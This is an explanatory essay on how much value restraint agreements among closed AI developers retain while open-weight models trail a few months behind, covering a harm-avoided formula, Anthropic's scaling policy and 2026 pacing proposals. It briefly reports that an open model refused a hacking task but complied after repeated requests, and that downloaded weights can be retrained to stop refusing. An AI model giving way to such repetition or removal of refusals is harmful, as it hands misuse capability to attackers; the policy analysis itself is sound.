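# Agreements among closed AI developers that reach only as far as their lead over open-weight models

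## What restraint is worth when open models follow a few months behind

A large AI model, like those behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a file of numbers called parameters, or weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the file can run the model. A model is closed if its developer keeps the file on its own servers and gives customers access through an app or a programming interface. It is open-weight if the developer puts the file online for anyone to download, run and modify. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 are closed, while DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Meta's Llama 4 are open-weight.

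Closed developers' lead over open-weight models limits what they can promise one another. Suppose the leading closed companies find that their newest models can break into well-defended computer networks, and agree to keep those models from the public for six months. If a company outside the agreement trains a comparable model and publishes the weights in month four, anyone with enough hardware will have the capability, and the agreement will protect nobody from it for the remaining two months.

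A lead-only agreement among closed AI developers stops affecting what the world can do once open-weight models catch up. The lead is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching the same level. A common estimate of the agreement's value multiplies the length of the lead by the extra risk that the closed models would have added during it. This calculation is simple but easy to get wrong, partly because of its inputs and partly because of what it leaves out.

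### Why a weight release is final

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, lists seven levels of access to AI models. They range from models that no outsider can use, through apps and programming interfaces, to models whose developers release the weights, training data and code with no limit on use. Most downloadable models are not open source in the strict sense, because their developers withhold the data and training code. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the most important step for misuse at the point where the weights become downloadable. After that, the developer can no longer tighten a filter, cancel an account, watch for suspicious use or shut the whole system down.

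Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take down an open-weight model, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* this is a real obstacle to casual misuse. But someone who kept a copy can post it again or run it privately. Filters and monitors run on the developer's servers, so people who download the weights don't get them. The model itself is trained to refuse harmful requests, but a user who has the weights can train it to stop refusing. Sometimes repeating the request is enough. In the tests behind *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after the testers asked a few more times.

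Flaws are also harder to fix in open-weight models. A company that hosts its model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while an open-weight developer can only publish an update and hope that people install it.

A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but cannot withdraw them once they are public. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat this asymmetry as one of the defining features of the field in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They do not oppose open release, and some of them work at Z.AI, the Chinese company that publishes the open-weight GLM models. They also explain at length why developers publish weights. Outsiders can inspect an open model and check its maker's claims. Organizations with sensitive data can run it on their own premises. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt it, and control over the technology spreads beyond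 a few rich firms. An agreement among closed developers does not weaken any of these motives.

No single government can control the release of open models. Commey (2026) observes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. According to Commey, DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 shortened any advantage American companies could have gained by withholding a similar model.

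People with quite different views of open models agree that the time before such a release is still useful. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, offers an optimistic reading in which closed labs cooperate on safety thresholds and the roughly six-month lag of open models gives defenders time to act. In April 2026, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, a newsletter essay defending open models, described the delay before open models reproduce a closed capability as "a total blessing".

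### Why closed developers lead, and why each lead runs out

Training a program to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) start from price falls like this one to explain who gets which capability, and when. Chips improve, so the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years for the processors used in AI. Algorithms also improve, so a given result takes less computation. In image recognition, the amount needed halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

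An investment of i dollars buys b = f_h(i) operations, and b operations produce a model with performance p = f_a(b). Together these give p = f_c(i), the performance that i dollars can buy. Pilz and colleagues call this relation compute efficiency. Over time, f_c(i) rises for every i.

The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls, so more and more developers can afford it. This is the access effect. The performance effect is the rise in what a given budget can achieve, for rich and poor developers alike.

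Pilz and colleagues describe how three developers gain a hypothetical "Capability X" as efficiency improves. At first none of them can reach it. The largest investor gets there first, followed by a company with a moderate budget and then an individual. By then the largest investor has built something much stronger than the other two can. Its lead on any one capability is therefore temporary, but its lead at the frontier can last as long as the difference in budgets does. Dangerous capabilities spread the same way, so a few large closed companies will usually reach them first, which is why their restraint has any value.

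The model also gives a rough estimate of how long a lead might last. Together, the chip and algorithm trends halve the cost of a fixed result about every six and a half months, close to what the ImageNet prices imply. A follower with half the leader's budget would then arrive six and a half months late, and one with a quarter of it thirteen months late. These trends are old and the algorithmic one comes from image recognition, so the figures are not a forecast for today's models. The model is more useful for showing that each doubling of the leader's budget relative to the follower's adds the same number of months to the lead, so outspending a rival extends it only slowly.

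Real leads can be longer or shorter than this suggests. Leading companies have lengthened theirs by raising their spending faster than everyone else and by no longer publishing their best methods. A ceiling on useful performance shortens a lead. Once a program reads handwritten digits with 99 percent accuracy, it has little room to improve, and the rest catch up. Followers can also avoid part of the cost by stealing a model's weights or by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

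Publishing weights is the biggest shortcut for followers, because once one well-funded developer releases its model, the others don't have to pay to train their own. The average follower's progress therefore matters little to a lead-only agreement. The lead ends when the first developer willing to publish its weights catches up.

Estimates of the lead vary with the test. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimates that on 3 December 2026 the best open model scored as well as the best public closed model had 93 days earlier. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months.

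### The calculation

Suppose a closed developer has a dangerous capability that it would otherwise release now, and the best open model will have the same capability in L months. The closed developers agree to delay release by d months. Let m be the extra harm per month that the closed release would cause, beyond what people can already do with the best open model.

As long as the delay lasts and the open model has not arrived, the agreement spares the world m each month. If the delay runs out first, the closed model comes out and the saving stops. If the open model arrives first, the saving stops as well, because anyone can now get the capability without the closed developers' help. So:

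harm avoided = m × min(d, L)

where min(d, L) is the smaller of the two numbers. Delay beyond L buys nothing.

In this example, m is 1 unit of harm per month. The unit is illustrative and doesn't correspond to anything anyone has measured.

| Agreed delay | Harm avoided if the lead is 4 months | Harm avoided if the lead is 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 2 |
| 6 months | 4 | 2 |

With a four-month lead, doubling the delay from three months to six raises the saving by only a third, and with a two-month lead it adds nothing. If companies agreed to a six-month delay when their lead was four months and the lead then shrank to two, the agreement would lose half its value even if every company kept to it.

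L has to be counted from the day the closed model would otherwise have come out. Raschka dates leads from public release and adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the technical lead can be longer than the published one. But a company that would have spent two months on testing anyway has used up two months of that longer lead before any agreed delay begins.

By the same reasoning, a company that delays alone loses most of the benefit as soon as a rival releases an equivalent model, closed or open. If the nearest closed rival is one month behind, delaying alone saves about 1 unit, however long the delay lasts. With an agreement that covers every closed developer near the frontier, the only remaining limit is L.

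#### What counts as m

In the formula, m is the monthly harm that gets past a released model's guards. The companies in a lead-only agreement are choosing between holding the model back and releasing it with refusals, filters, monitoring, and the power to ban a user or withdraw the model, not between secrecy and giving the weights away. Using the worst harm the model could do without those guards would therefore overstate the benefit of delay. If unguarded availability would cause 5 units of harm a month and a guarded release would cause 1, a four-month delay prevents 4 units of harm, but setting m to 5 would give 20.

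The true ratio could be more lopsided than that. In the baseline of Commey's model, Commey assumes that the misuse that survives a provider's controls is 4 percent of the opportunistic misuse that barely restricted open weights would allow. In the example, that would make m equal to 0.2, and the whole four-month lead would be worth less than 1 unit. So the better a company protects its released models, the less it achieves by holding them back.

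Because m counts only the harm beyond what the best open model already makes possible, it is a form of marginal risk, the standard that many researchers apply to releases of all kinds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that each release may add only a little risk, but a long run of such releases can still add a lot. For example, a closed model that goes slightly beyond the best open one looks acceptable because its m is small. A few months later the open models have caught up, and the next closed model is compared with this higher baseline, so m can stay small at every step while the total risk rises steeply.

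#### When m fades and L is uncertain

The formula holds m constant throughout the lead, but open models catch up gradually. Each intermediate release closes part of the gap and leaves less for the closed model to add. If m falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over four months, the whole lead is worth 2 units instead of 4. The first three months account for nearly all of that, so early restraint is worth more than late restraint.

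Nor does anyone know L in advance. Commey treats the time until an adversary gets hold of a substitute as random, with the same chance of success in every month that remains. Under that assumption, if L is now the average lead, the expected saving is

m × L × (1 − e^(−d/L))

If the open model arrives after four months on average, a three-month delay saves about 2.1 units and a six-month delay about 3.1. Both are less than the 3 and 4 in the table, because an open model that arrives early reduces the saving, while one that arrives after the delay has ended doesn't increase it. The claim that delay beyond L saves nothing is exactly true only when L is known. Here, the later months still have some value because the open model may arrive late, and extending the delay from three months to six saves about 1 more unit.

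### What the product leaves out

#### Benefits forgone

A model that can find security holes can also help to repair them, and it can do a great deal of other work besides. Let b be the benefit that the public loses in each month of delay. If the open model does not replace that benefit when it arrives, perhaps because few customers are able to run it, the account becomes

net gain = m × min(d, L) − b × d

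With m at 1, b at 0.5 and a four-month lead, a three-month delay has a net benefit of 1.5 units, a four-month delay 2 units, and a six-month delay only 1. With a two-month lead, the six-month delay does net harm. In the formula's simple form, the best delay is as long as the lead if m is larger than b, and no delay is worthwhile if b is larger than m, whatever the lead.

The size of b depends on what one expects from public access. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay from AI Futures Notes, attributes substantial benefits to it. When the public can use the best models, society has more warning of what is coming, power is less likely to concentrate in one company and a few government offices, and outside safety researchers have better systems to study and work with. The essay is tentative about the balance but argues that Anthropic should have released Claude Mythos, the model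 it held back in 2026 because of its hacking skills, soon after training it.

A delay shuts out some defenders. This is the main point of Commey's model, in which withholding delays only those who can't get a similar capability another way. A state agency or a rich criminal group may steal weights, distill a hosted model or buy access through a middleman, while a volunteer who maintains widely used software will probably do none of these. If adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, restriction gives adversaries an advantage. But in one of Commey's numerical cases, defenders find substitutes faster, and release then gives adversaries 3.7 times as much new capability as it gives defenders.

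#### Different leads for different people

L therefore depends on the actor. For an intelligence service that already has an equivalent model, L is zero, and withholding the closed model takes nothing away from it. Commey finds that, in this case, control makes sense only if it prevents enough misuse by everyone else to outweigh what the defenders lose.

For a small-time criminal, the lead can last well beyond the day the weights are published. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialized chips that run large models, for Kimi K3. Serving an open model on the scale of Mythos would take about a hundred high-end chips and cost something like $10,000 a day, according to what Interconnects calls rough estimates. Even these are enough to show that far more people can download such a model than can run it. A single L based on when the weights are published is too long for the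 most capable attackers and too short for the least capable.

#### A later open model

Delaying the public release of a closed model may also delay the open model that follows it. Public access to a strong closed model helps developers who are behind, because they can use it in their research and train on its outputs. AI Futures Notes calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, since it shrinks the closed developer's lead.

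Suppose again that unguarded availability causes 5 units of harm a month, the guarded release causes 1, and the lead is four months. The companies wait three months, and the open model arrives one month late because followers have had less to learn from. During that extra month the harm is 1 unit instead of 5, which adds 4 units to the 3 from the formula, for a total of 7. If the followers never relied on the closed model's outputs, the delay is still worth only 3 units. A modest difference in how much open developers are assumed to depend on distillation can therefore more than double the estimated value of the same delay.

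#### Preparation that lasts

The product covers only the period up to L, but work done before L can still be useful afterwards. During a delay, a company can practice managed access, which means giving the model to selected users, usually defenders, before or instead of releasing it generally. These users find and fix vulnerabilities in important software, and the fixes remain in place when the open model is released. Pilz and colleagues call the time before a dangerous capability spreads a "critical period", AISI describes the gap as preparation time, and the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer".

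In the running example, suppose the defenders' work cuts the harm from unguarded availability by 10 percent for 24 months. The gain is

0.10 × 5 × 24 = 12 units

which is three times the most that the product could yield with a four-month lead. Every unit of it falls after the open model's arrival, where the formula records nothing. Even a cut of 3 percent over the same two years would be worth 3.6 units, more than a three-month delay saves directly.

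Only the part of this protection that would not have happened without the delay counts as a benefit of the agreement. Under an immediate guarded release, more defenders would have had the model. The delay's narrower advantage is that, for a while, selected defenders have the capability and attackers lack even guarded access to it.

The protection also has to be in place in time. Commey counts a head start as real only if defenders finish deploying their protection before the adversary gets a substitute and before the window closes. If deployment happens at an average rate μ and substitution at an average rate λ, the probability of that for a window of length τ is

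μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's baseline rate of deployment implies that defenders need nearly five months on average to patch. If adversaries need an average of four, defenders finish first about 34 percent of the time within a three-month window and about 43 percent within a six-month window. Even an unlimited window would raise that to only 45 percent, because the adversary often finishes before the defenders do. In Commey's harsher case, where slow defenders face fast adversaries, a full year gives the defenders an 11 percent chance. Faster patching would help them far more than a longer agreement.

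Anyone who judges a lead-only agreement by the length of the lead alone leaves out factors that could reverse the verdict. Commey compared four policies, from permanent controlled access to barely restricted open weights, across 2,048 combinations of assumed inputs. The benefits of wider access and the rare failures of controlled systems affected the ranking at least as much as the speed of adversaries did, and each policy ranked first under at least one combination. Because the inputs are assumptions, the comparison cannot show which policy is best.

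### One delay or a standing rule

Everything so far concerns one model and one delay. Suppose instead that a dangerous capability of the same size appears every six months, m is 1, and the lead stays at four months. If the companies hold back only the first model for three months and then return to their old schedule, they save 3 units in total. If they hold back every such model for three months, they save 3 units every half year, or half a unit a month. The total reaches 12 after two years and keeps rising as long as they continue the delays.

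A company that postpones one model by three months but releases its successor on schedule has made a single delay. If the successor and the model after it also slip by three months, the company has adopted a standing rule, whether or not it thinks of it as one. Critics who dismiss a three-month delay as a one-off gain may be right about a single delay but wrong about a standing rule.

The limit at L applies to each round. If the lead shrinks to two months, the rule saves 8 units over two years instead of 12. Each round also forgoes 1.5 units of benefits, at 0.5 units a month, so the net gain per round is 1.5 units with a four-month lead and 0.5 with a two-month lead.

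If a rule made closed companies delay releases by their whole lead, the public would never get a closed model better than the best open one. The companies would be charging for something close to what others give away, and they would probably not keep to the rule voluntarily for long. AI Futures Notes considers a similar strategy, in which public models never advance the frontier and defenders always have much stronger ones. It says this might be the best protection against catastrophic misuse in the near to medium term, but would likely require discipline and cost the economy a great deal. The rule would also be fragile, and if it broke down, the public would get several months of progress at once, perhaps with less preparation than steady releases would have given.

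Release restraint limits outside access to a model that already exists but leaves the company free to use the model itself. Development restraint delays the training of stronger models, or the use of existing ones to build them. Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later. AI Futures Notes warns about what can happen during such a gap, when a company is using its best model to help build the next one and almost nobody outside knows how good that model is. The essay recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows its development and internal use.

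Slowing development changes the calculation because it shortens L. If closed developers stop training for three months while open ones continue, a four-month lead on the next capability shrinks to one month. It may shrink by less if the open developers rely on distillation, since they would have less to copy. Pilz and colleagues expect a coordinated pause to work only while few developers have the dangerous capability, and the access effect increases that number throughout the pause.

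## Existing commitments that depend on a lead or fit inside it

Anthropic has promised to delay its most advanced models under certain conditions while it has a significant lead. The promise is in Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks that took effect on 8 July 2026. It applies if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that its lead is significant.

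Under the appendix, if Anthropic also has strong evidence that all competitors that have, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and will delay until it can. Anthropic makes a weaker promise about individual safety measures. If a competitor has a clearly better measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything.

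### How an open-weight developer would affect the promise

Anthropic does not define "competitor" in the policy or mention open-weight models. The only test is whether a competitor has a highly capable model or soon will, so a company that publishes its weights counts if it meets that test.

If an open-weight developer came close enough to Anthropic, Anthropic's promise to delay while ahead would no longer apply. Its promise to match careful competitors would probably lapse too, because the open-weight developer would be unlikely to count as careful. For models this capable, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect weights from well-resourced thieves, roughly to level 4 on a security scale from the research organization RAND, and a developer that lets anyone download its weights can hardly argue that it meets this standard. A single open-weight developer at the frontier could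 therefore free Anthropic from both promises to delay, however careful the closed companies are.

Closed rivals can end the waiting much sooner than open models can. If the nearest closed rival is one month behind, Anthropic's promise to wait while ahead would last a month at most, even if the best open model is four months behind. The wait might never begin, because a rival one month away will "soon" have the model. If the rival is careful, Anthropic has to be equally careful, but it doesn't have to keep waiting for the open model. Anthropic does not specify how many months make a lead significant. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

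When a rival is close and cannot show that its model is safe, Anthropic promises disclosure instead of delay. If it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, and goes ahead partly because other companies' systems pose similar risks anyway, it must describe how its models compare with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, state the benefits of continuing, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major part, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve.

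Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to what other developers' models already do. This would put on record a total risk that grows through many small additions, but it would not stop that growth. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider a pause even in cases that Appendix A does not cover.

### What counts as highly capable

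A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. A model can cross the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automated research, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have brought before. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9 (a factor of 3 from more hardware times a factor of 3 from better algorithms), a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

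The doubled pace has to be measured against both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady pace does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

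A model's skill at hacking or designing weapons therefore does not trigger either promise to delay. For example, Appendix A did not require Anthropic to hold back Claude Mythos.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this filing with earlier ones, in which the company had designated none of its current models as exceeding the threshold. Anthropic based the new finding on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes.

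It is unclear whether Appendix A now applies. The promise to wait while ahead applies only if a highly capable model exists or is imminent, and Zinner notes that the filing does not name the future models or give a date for them. Outsiders cannot check the forecasts, because Anthropic redacted them. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, saw the unredacted version of the company's August risk report and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. Even if a highly capable model is imminent, the promise would bind Anthropic only if it had clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. Such evidence will be hard to find if its rivals are only a few months behind, so the promise may lapse without delaying a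 model.

### Why Anthropic gave up its earlier promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy did not formally depend on the company being ahead. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (Anthropic, 2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, no longer included that commitment.

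The company's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

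Williams and Freund describe a second reason in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would have led to very expensive safeguards or a pause.

The old promise also had exceptions. According to Williams and Freund, the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

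Before the rewrite, Anthropic's default was strong safeguards, which it could relax if its competitors did not match them. Its default is now weaker safeguards, and it adds stronger ones if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing. The old policy kept the stronger safeguards in place in that case, but Appendix A doesn't commit Anthropic to them. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

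Many people had taken the old commitment as firm. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). One commenter on the post recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had presented the policy as binding, and argued that a company has not committed itself to a pause if it can rewrite the commitment when the time comes. Karnofsky replied that his writing on such policies had generally discussed escape clauses, and that he had hoped for change mainly through regulation rather than a voluntary pause. The commenter's objection applies equally to Appendix A, because Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust. The company issued four revisions between April and July 2026.

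Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment, because they thought it made the deployment of dangerous models more likely. They later came to think that an honest, weaker policy was better than a strict one that Anthropic would not follow.

The collective action argument still allows some pauses. A company six months ahead can wait two months without letting anyone overtake it. The promise to wait while ahead is roughly the old commitment without the pauses that would let someone else take the lead.

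OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made their safeguards depend on what other developers do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that some protections benefit society only if all relevant organizations adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on theirs.

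OpenAI's clause fits the lead over open models more closely than Anthropic's promise does. It is triggered by a release, which everyone can see, while Anthropic's promise depends on a forecast of what competitors will soon develop. Downloaded weights lack a hosted model's safeguards, so the release of a sufficiently dangerous open model could give OpenAI grounds to relax its own safeguards when the closed lead ends. But the clause covers how well OpenAI guards a model and does not commit the company to delaying one.

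### The calls for a slower pace in autumn 2026

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The essay made three proposals. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the access of employees. Democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of development. The United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

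Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours. The heads of two leading closed companies had publicly backed the plan on the same day. But Anthropic's commitment does not slow anything by itself. Evaluators could help a later agreement by checking whether a company keeps a promise to wait, but a company has to make that promise first.

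Gold, a software engineer, wanted a different law that would require companies to release the weights of any model they offer to the public, but would exempt internal and research models. The closed lead in released models would then end on the day of release, and a company could stay ahead of open-weight models only by keeping its best models to itself.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes it in *What's In A Name?* (2026) as a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the accord encouraged steps similar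 to embedded evaluators across the industry.

None of these steps delays a model. One of the six companies, Meta, has published the weights of large models, so the accord reaches beyond purely closed developers. The six do not include the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and DeepSeek.

In a 19 October roadmap, Anthropic planned to produce a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company thought rules against deploying dangerous models might need a companion rule on the speed of research.

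Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, announced actual delays. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security measures keep up. It had also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, gives the dates as November to January. Lotz reports that the main purposes were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developer intends. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

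The essay also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the pledge in full and finds it hopelessly small. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon, and after the second essay revised the slower speed to 85.

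Amodei proposes that the law set a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. He also wants the government to be able to block training, internal use and commercial release if a model poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland (2026) quotes both passages in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

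Anthropic's November delays apply to its own models and place no requirements on open-weight developers. In July, Amodei wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that the company had never advocated banning such models. An American law could not directly compel a laboratory in China to wait. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei responds to the worry about China by pointing to other ways to slow it down, including three bills he supports, and by arguing that the American advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions.

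### What each measure restrains

| Measure | What it restrains | Whom it binds | What ends it | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix A, when Anthropic is ahead | Development and release | Anthropic | A strong safety argument, or the loss of a significant lead | Conditional promise |
| Appendix A, when competitors are careful | Development and release | Anthropic | Protections as good as the competitors' | Conditional promise |
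| Call for a slower pace, 12 September | No model directly | Anthropic, on evaluators only | No fixed term | Proposal, with one promise |
| White House accord, 29 September | No model directly | The companies that signed | Voluntary, so a company can leave | Agreement |
| Pause in general release, 30 November | Public release | Anthropic | Safety and security measures catching up | One company's decision |
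| Pretraining delay | Training | Anthropic | At least six weeks, longer if needed | One company's decision |
| 14-day wait | Internal use in AI research | Anthropic | Day 14 after training, for each frontier model | Experiment |
| 60 to 90 day wait | Internal use in AI research | Frontier companies, if it becomes law | Day 60 to 90, unless an agency extends it | Proposal |

None of these commitments is a full lead-only agreement. The accord is the only one that several companies signed, and its reported steps do not delay any model. The measures that do delay something bind only Anthropic.

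The November pause applies only to public release, and Anthropic is pausing alone, so most of the benefit ends when any rival releases an equivalent model. By Amodei's own account of the race, that will probably happen within a few months.

The table below compares the stated lengths of the other measures with the two estimates of the lead already mentioned, Raschka's 93 days on general tests and Barry's six to seven months on hacking.

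| Measure | Days | Share of a 93-day lead | Share of a six-to-seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 14 | 15% | 7–8% |
| Pretraining delay | 42 or more | 45% or more | 20–23% or more |
| Proposed legal wait | 60–90 | 65–97% | 28–49% |

All of them fit inside the lead at their minimum lengths, though the longest version of the legal wait barely fits if the lead is 93 days. The percentages can be misleading because restraining development also shortens the lead. If six weeks without pretraining put Anthropic six weeks behind where it would have been, a 93-day lead would shrink to 51 days.

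The six-week pretraining delay probably shortens Anthropic's lead by much less than six weeks, because other research continues in the meantime. Using a model of AI progress, Lifland estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. If that is right, Anthropic keeps nearly all of its lead, but the world gains very little time. The delay may still be worthwhile for the time it gives Anthropic to secure its model weights. If thieves published the weights, Anthropic would immediately lose its lead on that model, so six weeks of security work could protect far more of the lead than the delay takes away.

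The 14-day wait is shorter but recurs with every model that advances the frontier, so the delays can add up. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid acceleration, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and that of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model.

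Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 37 days, and that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström assumes six more generations of models before the critical point. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days if all research stopped during each of them, more than twice Gould and Bostock's 37-day estimate. Their results do not independently confirm Lifland's, because both analyses use models from the AI Futures Project. Lifland also warns that his estimates are highly uncertain.

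In his September essay, Amodei had aimed for much more time than this. According to Gould and Bostock, he argued that "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk. They conclude that the current proposals would not gain that much time. A year is also about four times Raschka's estimate of the lead and nearly twice Barry's. If closed developers slowed down by that much while open-weight developers kept their pace, open models would overtake closed ones well before the year was over.

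## The case that a few months are worth buying

The delays that closed companies have announced or proposed so far last weeks or months. People who think such short delays are worthwhile expect a dangerous capability to reach almost everyone anyway, and they want to use the time before it does.

Toner developed this view in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* while arguing against a stricter one, that governments must keep dangerous models out of circulation indefinitely. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed doing this by tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner agrees that AI may soon make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that terrorists will try, that nobody can reliably stop them today, and that one success could kill thousands or even millions of people.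 But she thinks that the proposed measures, though each may be useful, could not together keep such models out of circulation for more than a couple of years.

### Why permanent denial fails

Each year it costs more to train the world's best model and less to match an existing one. According to Toner, a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. This is the access effect that Pilz and colleagues described, and Toner uses it to separate two kinds of policy target.

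A frontier target moves with the technology. A government may want to know how fast companies are approaching human-level AI, or to limit how many can compete at the top. For either goal, it can concentrate on the few largest training runs, however capable the models become. A fixed-capability target is a set level of skill, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. More people can afford that level every year, so a government would have to watch a growing number of them. Export controls on chips can reduce the number of companies able to build a cluster of several hundred thousand processors, but they can't stop someone from setting up eight in a basement.

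Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch large stockpiles and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Their controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

For both hacking and bioweapons, an attacker needs a model that is good enough, not the best one. An agreement among the few companies at the frontier therefore works only until someone else builds a model that capable.

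Toner says many supporters of open models stop at this point and conclude that restriction is pointless. She objects that the danger remains and needs some other answer. She also finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want roughly what she wants, such as delaying open releases of new capabilities by a year or two.

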